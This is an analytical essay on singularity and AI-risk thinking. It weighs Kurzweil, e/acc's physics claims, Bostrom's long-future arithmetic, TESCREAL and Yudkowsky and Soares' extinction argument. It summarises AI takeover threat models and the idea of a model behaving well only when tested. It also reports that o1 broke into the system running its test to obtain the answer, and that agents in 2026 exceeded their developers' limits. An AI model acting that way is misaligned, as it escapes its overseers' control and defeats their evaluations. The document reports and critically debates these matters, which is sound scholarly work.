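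But people also excuse failed predictions outside religion. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts about their failed forecasts, they often told him that they had almost been right or that the events were only delayed. Kurzweil's lenient marking of his own predictions therefore shows that he is attached to his theory, as experts in many fields are, and is not by itself a sign of faith.

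The end of 2029 will be an unusually clear test of how Kurzweil responds to the result, because his bet with Kapor can only be won or lost. He has already said that 2033 would be close enough, but he has not said which year would be too late.

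## Optimisation as the goal of history: effective accelerationism and Bostrom's solved world

Kurzweil wrote that people would have to repeal capitalism to stop the advance of technology. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022, goes further. It claims that the laws of physics favour this advance and that people ought to speed it up. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear advanced AI.

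According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, and the investor Marc Andreessen invoked the movement in a 2023 manifesto. Two months after the announcement, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the movement its theory, which runs roughly as follows:

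1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Living things do this well and copy themselves, so evolution is a special case of the tendency.
3. Intelligence does it faster, because it finds patterns that lead to more resources.
4. Firms and states compete for resources much as organisms do, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
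5. People should therefore help the process along and keep regulators from slowing it down.

Effective accelerationists say the process is heading towards a "technocapital singularity", in which intelligence leaves biology behind and spreads to the stars. They give no date. They credit the first step of their argument to the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the tendency dissipative adaptation.

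### What England's physics shows

England's work starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose that a process releases an amount of heat Q into surroundings at temperature T. Then

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

where kT is roughly the energy of the random jolts that molecules get at that temperature. A process that releases 10 kT of heat is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This explains why such a process is hard to undo, but not why it should start in the first place. Dry firewood would release a great deal of heat by burning, yet it can sit in a shed for years.

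England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used the same reasoning to calculate the least heat that a living thing must release when it copies itself. The minimum is higher for copies that form quickly and fall apart slowly. He estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium releases less than three times its minimum, and he was impressed by how little heat it wasted. For one reaction by which a strand of RNA copies itself, he put the minimum at 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts much longer, so its minimum would be 16, which is too high for it to copy itself this way at the same speed. Nothing in the calculation favours organisms that release more heat than they must.

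Even this result may prove less than it seemed to. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the underlying physics but argues that England misapplied it. England assumed that each replicator has a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of turning back into its exact ingredients. Kolchinsky shows that, under these assumptions, the minimum heat per copy would grow without limit as the population grew, which is impossible. If replicators decay into other waste products instead, growth and decay are separate processes, and no general law links their rates to the heat.

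E/acc relies on a later paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compared two outcomes, A and B, that a system might reach while an outside force drives it. In simplified form, their result is

ln(P_A / P_B) = disorder + access + heat − scatter

where each term is the value for A minus the value for B:

- **disorder:** how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome (as a logarithm)
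- **access:** how easily the system could retrace its route, which is higher when the barriers along the way are low
- **heat:** the average heat released on the way, in units of kT
- **scatter:** a measure of how much that heat varies from one run to the next

Dissipative adaptation is the claim that the outcome that releases more heat is more likely, other things being equal, but they often aren't. Suppose outcome A releases 10 kT more heat than outcome B, but high barriers make A's access term lower by 12. The natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's is then −2, so B is about seven times as likely. Perunov and colleagues themselves warn that maximising the average heat alone does not predict the likely outcome.

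In their simplest model of the effect, a particle sits in the middle of three equal wells and can jump left or right. The researchers move the left-hand well and its barrier up and down very quickly. If the barrier is normally ten times kT, the particle jumps left about 27 times as often as right, according to their formula, and its leftward jumps typically release heat. However, they designed the model so that a jump back is equally likely from either side, which removes the main competing effect.

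England and other colleagues later looked for a more practical rule. In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021) put three small robots inside a ring. Each robot had two flapping arms that did not touch the ground, so it could move only when the robots pushed one another. The group spent over 99 per cent of its time in 0.1 per cent of the possible arrangements, moving in regular "dances" in which the flapping caused the least random jostling. A different flapping pattern produced different dances, and random movements destroyed the order. The robots did organise themselves, but they did so by settling where they rattled least, which is not the same as capturing as much energy as possible.

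Physicists still treat dissipative adaptation as a hypothesis. *Quantum dissipative adaptation with cascaded photons* (2023) presents its results as a step towards making it a general principle. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) describes a model in which the best self-organisation does not always consume the most work.

### From a tendency to a destiny

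Jezos and bayeslord extend this hypothesis to the whole future, writing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The most careful reply, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, accepts England's derivation and examines where it applies. The theory requires a system with an outside source that does work on it and an outside sink that absorbs its heat. The Earth qualifies because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it, so the theory does not apply to the universe as a whole.

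The theory does not predict life even on a planet that meets its conditions. A tree turns sunlight into sugar and then into heat, but bare soil also turns sunlight into heat. A forest absorbs more sunlight than sand because it is darker, but so does black rock. Mercury is lifeless, yet it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth, because it is smaller but closer to the sun. The two planets differ in their chemistry, which enters the equation only through its other terms. Nobody can calculate those terms for a planet, so the theory fits a living planet and a lifeless one equally well.

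The later steps of e/acc's argument rely even less on England's work. Jezos and bayeslord borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. They conclude that regulation is harmful because it reduces variety. But Fisher's theorem concerns inherited differences in reproduction, and a firm that makes a dangerous product can still do harm while adding variety to the market.

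Effective accelerationists have a better argument that does not depend on physics. Central planners see only part of a complex economy and rely on simple models, so people running competing experiments often find uses for a technology that no planner would have thought of. This is a good reason to be wary of detailed control, though companies also rely on simple models and do not pay for all the damage they cause.

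They are also confident that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will not take over, because conscious ones will outcompete them, but they offer no evidence that consciousness gives this advantage. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Jezos by reporting that he does not expect AI to kill everyone, since a world with less consciousness would have less value. That loss of value would be a reason to hope AI does not kill everyone, but it does not make the outcome less likely.

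### From what happens to what is good

Even if the physics did show that energy-hungry civilisations were bound to spread, it would not follow that anyone should help them. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" for her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor could be right about how nutrients such as nitrogen return to the soil, but that would not be a reason to let her die.

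A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that when critics raise this objection, e/acc supporters answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. If that were true, helping the universe would be just as pointless, because the outcome would happen anyway. A supporter could reply that the outcome is inevitable but its timing can change, as many Marxists believed about the revolution. This is consistent, but the supporter then has to explain why sooner is better.

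That explanation has to name an objective, because to optimise is to find the option that scores highest on some measure. In one possible future, ten billion people live happily on 20 terawatts of power, about what humanity uses now. In another, automated factories with no conscious minds use 20,000 terawatts to build more factories. The second future scores higher if the objective is to capture energy, and the first scores higher if it is happiness. Thermodynamics cannot settle which objective to choose. Jezos and bayeslord avoid the choice. They write sometimes of converting free energy into entropy and sometimes of converting it into "utility", as though the two always rose together.

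The religious comparison fits e/acc's language well, because e/acc asks for "faith" in the process of adaptation and says the universe has a will that people should follow. Calling that will thermodynamic makes it sound like physics, but England's equations describe probabilities and don't show that the universe wants anything.

### A world with nothing left to do

Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is best known for warning about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes instead that everything goes well. He imagines a civilisation at technological maturity, meaning that it has nearly all the control over nature that anyone could ever achieve. If it also governs itself wisely, it becomes a "solved world", in which no practical problem still needs human effort.

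Losing paid work would be the easier problem, because people without jobs could still exercise, study and bring up children. But Bostrom points out that most of these activities are partly means to an end. A pill could replace the jog that keeps somebody healthy, a machine could write a language directly into the brain, and a robot might look after a child better than the parents can. People could alter their minds to stop feeling bored, but they would then have to ask whether feeling content is enough.

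Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive. People could still enjoy pleasure and beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, an idea he takes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued that people in utopia would play games. In golf, for example, carrying the ball to the hole by hand would not count as playing. Some purposes would come from other people, such as a promise to your grandmother to visit her grave, which a robot could not keep for you.

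These goods compete for time and attention, and perfect control over nature does not determine how to rank them. Solving the world's practical problems therefore does not identify a single optimum. At technological maturity, one person might choose uninterrupted bliss, while another might choose difficult games with a real chance of losing. Technology also cannot satisfy two people who both want to be the champion.

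In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would follow if the world were solved, without forecasting that it will be. Data on chip prices could therefore neither support nor refute his answer. A better criticism would be that he has overlooked some human purpose that would survive in such a world, or that a perfectly governed world makes no sense when people disagree about what good government is.

In some of his other work, Bostrom does make cautious claims about where technology is heading. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the view that AI will inevitably transform society "strong transformationalism", and find it in Vinge and Kurzweil. They call the view that it probably will "weak transformationalism". Their example is a 2009 essay in which Bostrom says a posthuman future depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. They suspect that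 some belief in a fixed direction of history still influences *Superintelligence*.

Christians have asked the same question about heaven that Bostrom asks about a solved world. At the end of *The City of God*, Augustine wrote that the blessed would rest, see, love and praise. He expected this to happen, whereas Bostrom uses his solved world to find out which of our reasons for living depend on having problems.

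### The arithmetic of very large futures

E/acc needed a reason to think that sooner is better. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already supplied one, then argued that safety matters far more than speed. He wrote that suns are now "heating empty rooms" and wasting energy that future people could use, and he estimated how many people that might be:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars.
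- If each star supports 10¹⁰ people, the total population is 10²³.
- If computers around each star perform 10⁴² operations a second and a mind needs 10¹⁷, each star supports 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the total is 10³⁸.

If each life lasts about a century, each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives on the smaller estimate. That is a reason for speed, but Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses only 1 per cent of it, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

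By the same figures, far smaller changes in risk also matter. At 10²³ lives a century, a billion years contains 10³⁰ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion, or 10⁻¹⁸, therefore saves a trillion (10¹²) lives on average, more than a hundred times as many as are alive today. On this arithmetic, it would matter more than preventing a famine, a world war or any other disaster that leaves survivors to rebuild. Nobody could detect such a small change in the risk.

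Kurzweil has to persuade readers that the singularity will come, but Bostrom's readers only have to accept that settling the galaxies is possible, because the number of lives at stake is so large. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone can do it, 10³⁰ lives become an expected 10²⁴, and a one-in-a-trillion change in the risk is still worth a trillion lives.

Bostrom makes a related argument about whether people alive today might live to see this future. He argues that forecasts of technology have such a poor record that nobody should put the chance of a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing below, say, 1 per cent. That record justifies doubt, but it can't justify a minimum of 1 per cent for every bold forecast, because more than a hundred incompatible futures can't each have a chance of at least 1 per cent.

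Many philosophers think that reasoning from tiny chances of enormous gains is flawed. Bostrom gave an example in 2009 in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with an astronomically large reward. However unlikely Pascal finds this, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

Defenders reply that the real risks are not tiny. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. A policy that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of today's eight billion people. This is a strong reply, but it makes the appeal to the galaxies unnecessary, since saving 80 million people is already worth a great deal of effort.

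The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) found a problem that remains even if you accept very large numbers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries on average. If you remove this century's risk but not the later risks, the average rises to five. With a constant risk r, the expected number of centuries rises from (1 − r)/r to 1/r, a gain of one century whatever r is. Reducing risk this century therefore has astronomical value only if later centuries are much safer.

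Bostrom's supporters expect that once people live around many stars, no single disaster can kill everyone. They may be right about natural disasters and ordinary wars, but it is less clear that distance would protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence, which could travel too.

Another dispute is about whose lives count. On the view Bostrom calls person-affecting, only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter, so a person who is never born has lost nothing. He recognised that this view changes the conclusion. In the following invented example, the careful policy is slower but safer, and I assume that six billion of the people alive today will still be alive in 20 years.

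| | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced technology arrives | In 20 years | In 100 years |
| Chance that humanity survives until then | 80% | 90% |
| People alive today who benefit, on average | 4.8 billion | Almost none |
| Future lives, on average | 8 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10²⁹ |

The fast policy is the better choice for benefiting people alive today, but the careful one is better for creating as many future lives as possible, so people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about which to choose.

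This is awkward for e/acc because the best case for hurrying is that people alive today might otherwise die before the benefits arrive, and Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular loyalty to biological humans. If they want as much intelligence in the universe as possible, Bostrom's argument implies that they should put safety first. They could answer that stagnation on one planet is the greater danger, but that claim needs evidence. They could also answer that machines which replaced us would count as success, but most people would reject that objective.

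### One bundle or seven movements?

Bostrom's calculation later became a common argument for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group longtermism with six other ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism (an optimistic transhumanist movement of the 1990s), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to expansion into space), rationalism (the online community around Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism.

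Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia through AGI, and that this vision has roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 list of threats to humanity includes "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than others. In a 1996 email he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and he apologised for it in 2023. Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI continues an old habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that it harms people now for the promised benefit of imaginary people.

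James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of this argument in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and pointing out that transhumanism also has a left-wing tradition. Huxley's own history is mixed, since he co-wrote a 1935 book attacking Nazi ideas about race. Early eugenicists had people sterilised by force, whereas most transhumanists defend each person's right to choose. Gebru and Torres would say that voluntary enhancement can still treat some kinds of people as inferior, as disability activists have long argued. But they would have to show this for each proposal, and Huxley's presidency does not establish it.

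The bundle is more convincing as a social history than as an account of what anyone believes. Effective altruists have given large sums to prevent malaria, which has nothing to do with AGI, and many of them want to slow AI down, while e/acc supporters want to speed it up. Still, people who fear AGI have often worked in the same institutions and taken money from the same donors as people who long for it. Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on the risk of extinction, was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

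Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can establish that it is safe for its purpose. They recommend building systems for definite tasks instead. Companies do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with hacking, but a model that passes may still have dangers that nobody thought to test for.

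## Yudkowsky and the story that ends in extinction

Some people who now fear AGI used to long for it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known example. As a teenager, he thought reaching the singularity was the purpose of life. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligence would kill us all. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field.

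### What he believed at seventeen

Yudkowsky recalls in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) borrowing one of Vinge's books from the library and reading a sentence about the world passing beyond our understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996 he announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, on a mailing list (Yudkowsky 1996). It offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

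Two weeks later, in a discussion headed "Singularity-worship", Yudkowsky defended himself against the charge that he was relying on faith. He called the coming minds "Powers", and his argument that they would be good ran roughly as follows:

1. We pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. The chain ends in desires that evolution or our upbringing gave us, and nothing justifies those.
2. If life has a meaning, it must be a goal that justifies itself, so it would be the same for every mind.
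3. A mind far beyond ours would question all its goals automatically, so it would look for this one.
4. If what it finds can override the goals its builders gave it, it will act ethically.

Yudkowsky reasoned, in a kind of wager, that the Powers will know any objective meaning our lives have. If our lives have none, he did not care, ethically speaking, "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He also advised against giving the machines anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because such rules could backfire.

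The weak point is the condition in the fourth step, which he mentioned but did not examine. Five years later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something engineers would have to design. In a series of autobiographical essays from 2008, he explained where his earlier reasoning had gone wrong.

One mistake was about goals. A mind can judge its goals only by standards it already has. If a machine cares only about counting grains of sand, thinking harder will make it better at counting but give it no reason to stop. The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The other mistake was the wager. People have good reason to care about their friends and their lives even if nothing in the universe obliges a machine to care about them too, so there was always something to lose. Yudkowsky concluded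 that he might have destroyed the world if anybody had given him the means to carry out his early plans.

At that time, Yudkowsky still hoped to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. By April 2022 he had given up on solving the problem in time, and he wrote that humanity should try to "die with dignity". He published this on April Fools' Day but has not taken it back.

| | 1996 | 2025 |
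|---|---|---|
| The decisive event | Minds smarter than ours | Minds smarter than ours |
| What those minds will want | Whatever is truly good | Something strange that nobody chose |
| What happens to people | "They won't knock us off" | Everyone dies |
| What the reader should do | Get there as fast as possible | Stop anyone from getting there |

Yudkowsky still expected superintelligence to arrive, but he reversed almost everything else in the story. He kept the idea that it would put atoms to new uses, writing in a 2008 paper that an AI need not hate you to find another use for the atoms you are made of. It counts in his favour that he gave up a belief he had built his life around because of arguments that anyone can check. But those arguments concern what a superintelligence would want, and do not address the belief he held throughout, that such a mind would quickly have overwhelming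 power.

### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that superintelligence is certain to arrive. They claim that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, the result is almost certain. Their case has eight steps:

1. Machines can surpass people at nearly every mental task, and companies are trying to build machines that do. *Observation, extended to machines that don't exist yet.*
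2. Engineers grow these systems instead of designing them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody can read a system's aims from the numbers. *Observation.*
3. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things, because persistence helps it succeed. *Observation, so far on fairly short tasks.*
4. What it ends up wanting will differ from what its trainers intended. *Mostly analogy.*
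5. Hardly any of the things it might want, pursued as far as possible, would leave people alive. *Thought experiment.*
6. If its aims conflict with ours, it will win. *Analogy.*
7. Engineers cannot learn from a fatal mistake, so their methods have to work the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. *Logic, supported by analogy.*
8. So if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

For the third step, the authors describe a 2024 test of how well OpenAI's o1 model could hack. The testers had accidentally left the target computer switched off, so the model broke into the system that ran the test and got the answer from there. Nobody had taught it to do that, but we may learn little from this test about how a system would behave over years.

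The fourth step depends on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar gave them energy to survive and have children. Their descendants use contraception and drink diet cola, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Selection for one result thus produced creatures who want other things, which became obvious only once they had new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI, so good behaviour in today's tests does not reassure them.

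The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, objected in his review that AI companies have far more control over AI systems than evolution had over humans. They can reward the behaviour they want directly, test a system in thousands of invented situations, look inside it and start again. In his view the comparison shows that training can go wrong, not that it almost certainly will. This seems right. Yudkowsky can answer that a clever system might recognise the tests and behave well only during them, but nobody has measured how likely that is either.

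Critics of the fifth step ask why a machine with the whole solar system to use would bother with the Earth, which catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. But rich people give small parts of their fortunes to things they care about slightly. The dispute is therefore about whether a system trained on human writing, by people who want it to be kind, would care about us even slightly. Yudkowsky thinks it would not, or that it would care in a distorted way that we wouldn't like.

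Chess is their main example for the sixth step. As with Deep Blue, you can predict that a top program will beat you without predicting its moves. However, a chess program knows all the rules and sees the whole board. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that intelligence is not a single power that we can extrapolate from animals to people to machines, and that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that some later model will pass us in the same way, and that this is enough for his argument. Alexander is right that "more intelligent" makes sense without a precise scale. His reply is weaker against Pinker's point about experiments, because a machine trying to make a new virus might still have to wait for cells to grow.

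The seventh step divides readers most sharply. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, thought that it relied on an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump in ability, without properly defending the idea. If systems improve gradually, engineers can learn from the failures of weaker ones and use them to help control the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, however gradual the improvement, there must still be a first system that could kill everyone if it tried. That is true, but the first pilot to carry passengers across an ocean also had only one attempt at that flight, and shorter flights had been good preparation. The danger depends on how much the first system able to kill everyone differs from the one before it, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't know that.

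These doubts add up. If the fourth, fifth, sixth and seventh steps each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before, the chance that all four were right would be 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, each would need a chance of about 98.7 per cent. Yudkowsky's standard reply is that such calculations commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won, and Yudkowsky's explanation is that a candidate who clears the first few hurdles is probably stronger than we thought and more likely to clear the rest. This is a good reason to distrust a low estimate made by multiplying casual guesses, but not a reason to put each step above 98 per cent.

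Reviewers who accept most of the steps can therefore believe in a serious risk of extinction without believing the claim in the book's title. They may also reject the international treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, which would halt the work everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring, and that states should be prepared to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

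### An apocalypse without a heaven

In 2019 the anthropologist Beth Singler compared two groups that talk about the future of AI. She found "existential despair" on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, and "existential hope" at a transhumanist conference in Britain, where about sixty people, mostly young men, discussed how to abolish suffering. One speaker there told them they should do more than write journal articles. Singler sees anxiety beneath both the hope and the despair. Both groups, like earlier prophets, criticize the present and call for action when they describe the future.

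Her example of despair is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a forum member posted in 2010. He imagined a future AI so committed to doing good that it would punish, perhaps forever, anyone who had known it might exist and had not helped build it. The idea badly frightened some readers. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage", and the ban made the thought experiment famous. Forum members themselves compared it to Pascal's wager and to the hell they had heard about in Sunday school.

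The episode shows that people who mostly describe themselves as non-religious can frighten one another with an idea very like damnation. It is weaker evidence about the argument in the 2025 book. Yudkowsky did not propose the basilisk, and the AI he describes kills people because they are in its way, whatever they believe, not to judge or punish them.

The comparison with apocalypticism works better for the overall shape of the story. In it, a single event divides history in two and affects everybody on Earth, probably within the lives of people now living, and a small group understands this while most people carry on as usual. Yudkowsky's story has a counterpart to the beasts in the Book of Daniel but not to the kingdom that follows them, so it ends without fulfilment. He still thinks a superintelligence that shared our values could give people a wonderful future, but he thinks nobody alive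 knows how to build one.

In three respects the comparison fails:

- **The end is avoidable.** The title of the book begins with "If", and the last chapters explain how governments could prevent the disaster. William Miller's followers could prepare for 22 October 1844, but they could not cancel it.
- **Nobody in the story wants it.** The Book of Revelation closes with a prayer for Christ to come soon. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be delighted to be wrong.
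- **The authors argue for it.** A reader can reject the comparison with evolution and keep the rest, whereas nobody could refute one of Daniel's beasts.

The first of these has its own religious parallel in the Book of Jonah. The prophet warns the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They change their ways, God spares them, and Jonah is furious that his prediction has failed. A conditional warning like this is meant to prevent what it predicts, so if a treaty did stop superintelligence, nobody would find out whether the book was right.

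The third respect also needs a qualification, because Yudkowsky and Soares say little about what would count against their forecast before the end. They compare it to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which anyone can do without knowing where each molecule will go, and they decline to give a date. Physicists trust the ice cube prediction because they have a tested theory of heat and have watched ice melt. Yudkowsky and Soares have no tested theory of superintelligence and have never observed one. Still, some results ought to lower their confidence. For instance, researchers might learn to read a system's aims from its numbers and find that those aims stay close to what its trainers intended as the system becomes more capable.

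### Reference class tennis

People who distrust detailed arguments about the future often prefer to look at how a set of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class, turned out. In January 2010 a LessWrong contributor applied this method to the forum's own beliefs. He put belief in the singularity in the same class as all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. He argued that this class is huge and has a success rate of 0 per cent, so the singularity is very unlikely.

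Commenters replied that new worlds had arrived, citing farming and the Industrial Revolution. Others pointed out that the record of extinction forecasts can only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

A formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on the choice of class. Suppose that before looking at any cases we consider every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. If *s* cases out of *n* then turn out to be successes, the probability that the next one will succeed is

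(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a run of failures never brings the probability down to zero. The prophecy counts in the next table are invented for illustration.

| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world, counted one by one | 200 | 0 | 1/202 = 0.5% |
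| The same prophecies, counted once per religious tradition | 10 | 0 | 1/12 = 8% |
| The 200 prophecies, plus the Industrial Revolution | 201 | 1 | 2/203 = 1% |
| The arrival of a new kind of designer: evolution, then human minds | 2 | 2 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Other kinds of human that shared the Earth with ours and died out | 4 | 4 | 5/6 = 83% |

The answers range from 0.5 to 83 per cent, and even for the same prophecies, counting them differently changes the answer by a factor of sixteen. The rows also cover different outcomes, since the first four are about whether the world will be transformed and only the last is about whether the less capable party dies out. Scientists still disagree about how far our ancestors were to blame for that. Someone who wants a particular answer can easily find a class that supports it.

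Freitas-Groff (2023) made a more careful attempt in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He collected the reference classes that people had proposed and used them to estimate starting probabilities of 5 to 60 per cent that AGI would take control. Most of the classes did not support better-than-even odds of catastrophe, which counts against near-certainty, but the range is too wide to support many other conclusions. Past forecasts about AI are another possible reference class. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts disagreed wildly and did no better than non-experts. This is a good reason to doubt anybody's date, but it is not evidence about what such a machine would do.

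Yudkowsky answered the 2010 post within weeks. He accepted that predicting from past cases works very well for some things. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they usually did. Past cases were a good guide there because each essay is much like the last, but he argued that self-improving AI is not much like anything. Robin Hanson grouped it with farming and industry and concluded that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that, if forced to choose a group, he would put it with the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence. He called this exchange "reference class tennis" and refused to continue it. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that this would produce only "weak, vague predictions".

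Yudkowsky was right about the tennis, and the table supports him. But "everyone dies" is a strong and specific prediction. The book also relies on analogies exactly where it lacks direct evidence, and evolution differs from a training program at least as much as the singularity differs from the Book of Daniel. By the standard he set in 2010, Yudkowsky could say that superintelligence may well be fatal, but probably not much more.

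### "More than ten per cent"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's lives. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he later said colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the "endgame" and of "crunch time for humanity".

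The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), said that Coxon was right. According to CBS News, he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, supported Coxon in a personal capacity. Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models could not cause extinction, so their warnings were about systems that nobody has built.

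Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left before he owned any of his shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This makes his warning hard to dismiss as an advertisement and shows that he was sincere, though Miller was sincere too. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. In 2026 AI agents at several companies acted outside the limits their developers had set. This is evidence that training does not reliably control such systems, but not that they want anything that would require our deaths or that they could cause them.

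Hubinger's figure is not unusual. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter gave 1 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has called 10 per cent "not unreasonable", but also said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

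The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they reissue an argument they first made in 2024. They argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a tested theory or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no suitable past cases, and no tested theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the paths of asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, and stating it as a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether readers would believe them if they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI.

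The engineer Jake Gold made a similar complaint about Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), and added that Hubinger had only finished college in 2019. A recent graduation date is a poor reason to reject an estimate, since nobody has decades of experience with superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no validated method supports these numbers, but the same objection applies to low numbers. Someone who says the risk is negligible has no better method than Hubinger, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. Cotra (2026) worries about extinction, but in *Science and speculation* she is more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than most people who share her fears. She values the strict rules about evidence that let scientists with different starting beliefs agree, but points out how slow they can be. Svante Arrhenius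 estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached even a rough consensus.

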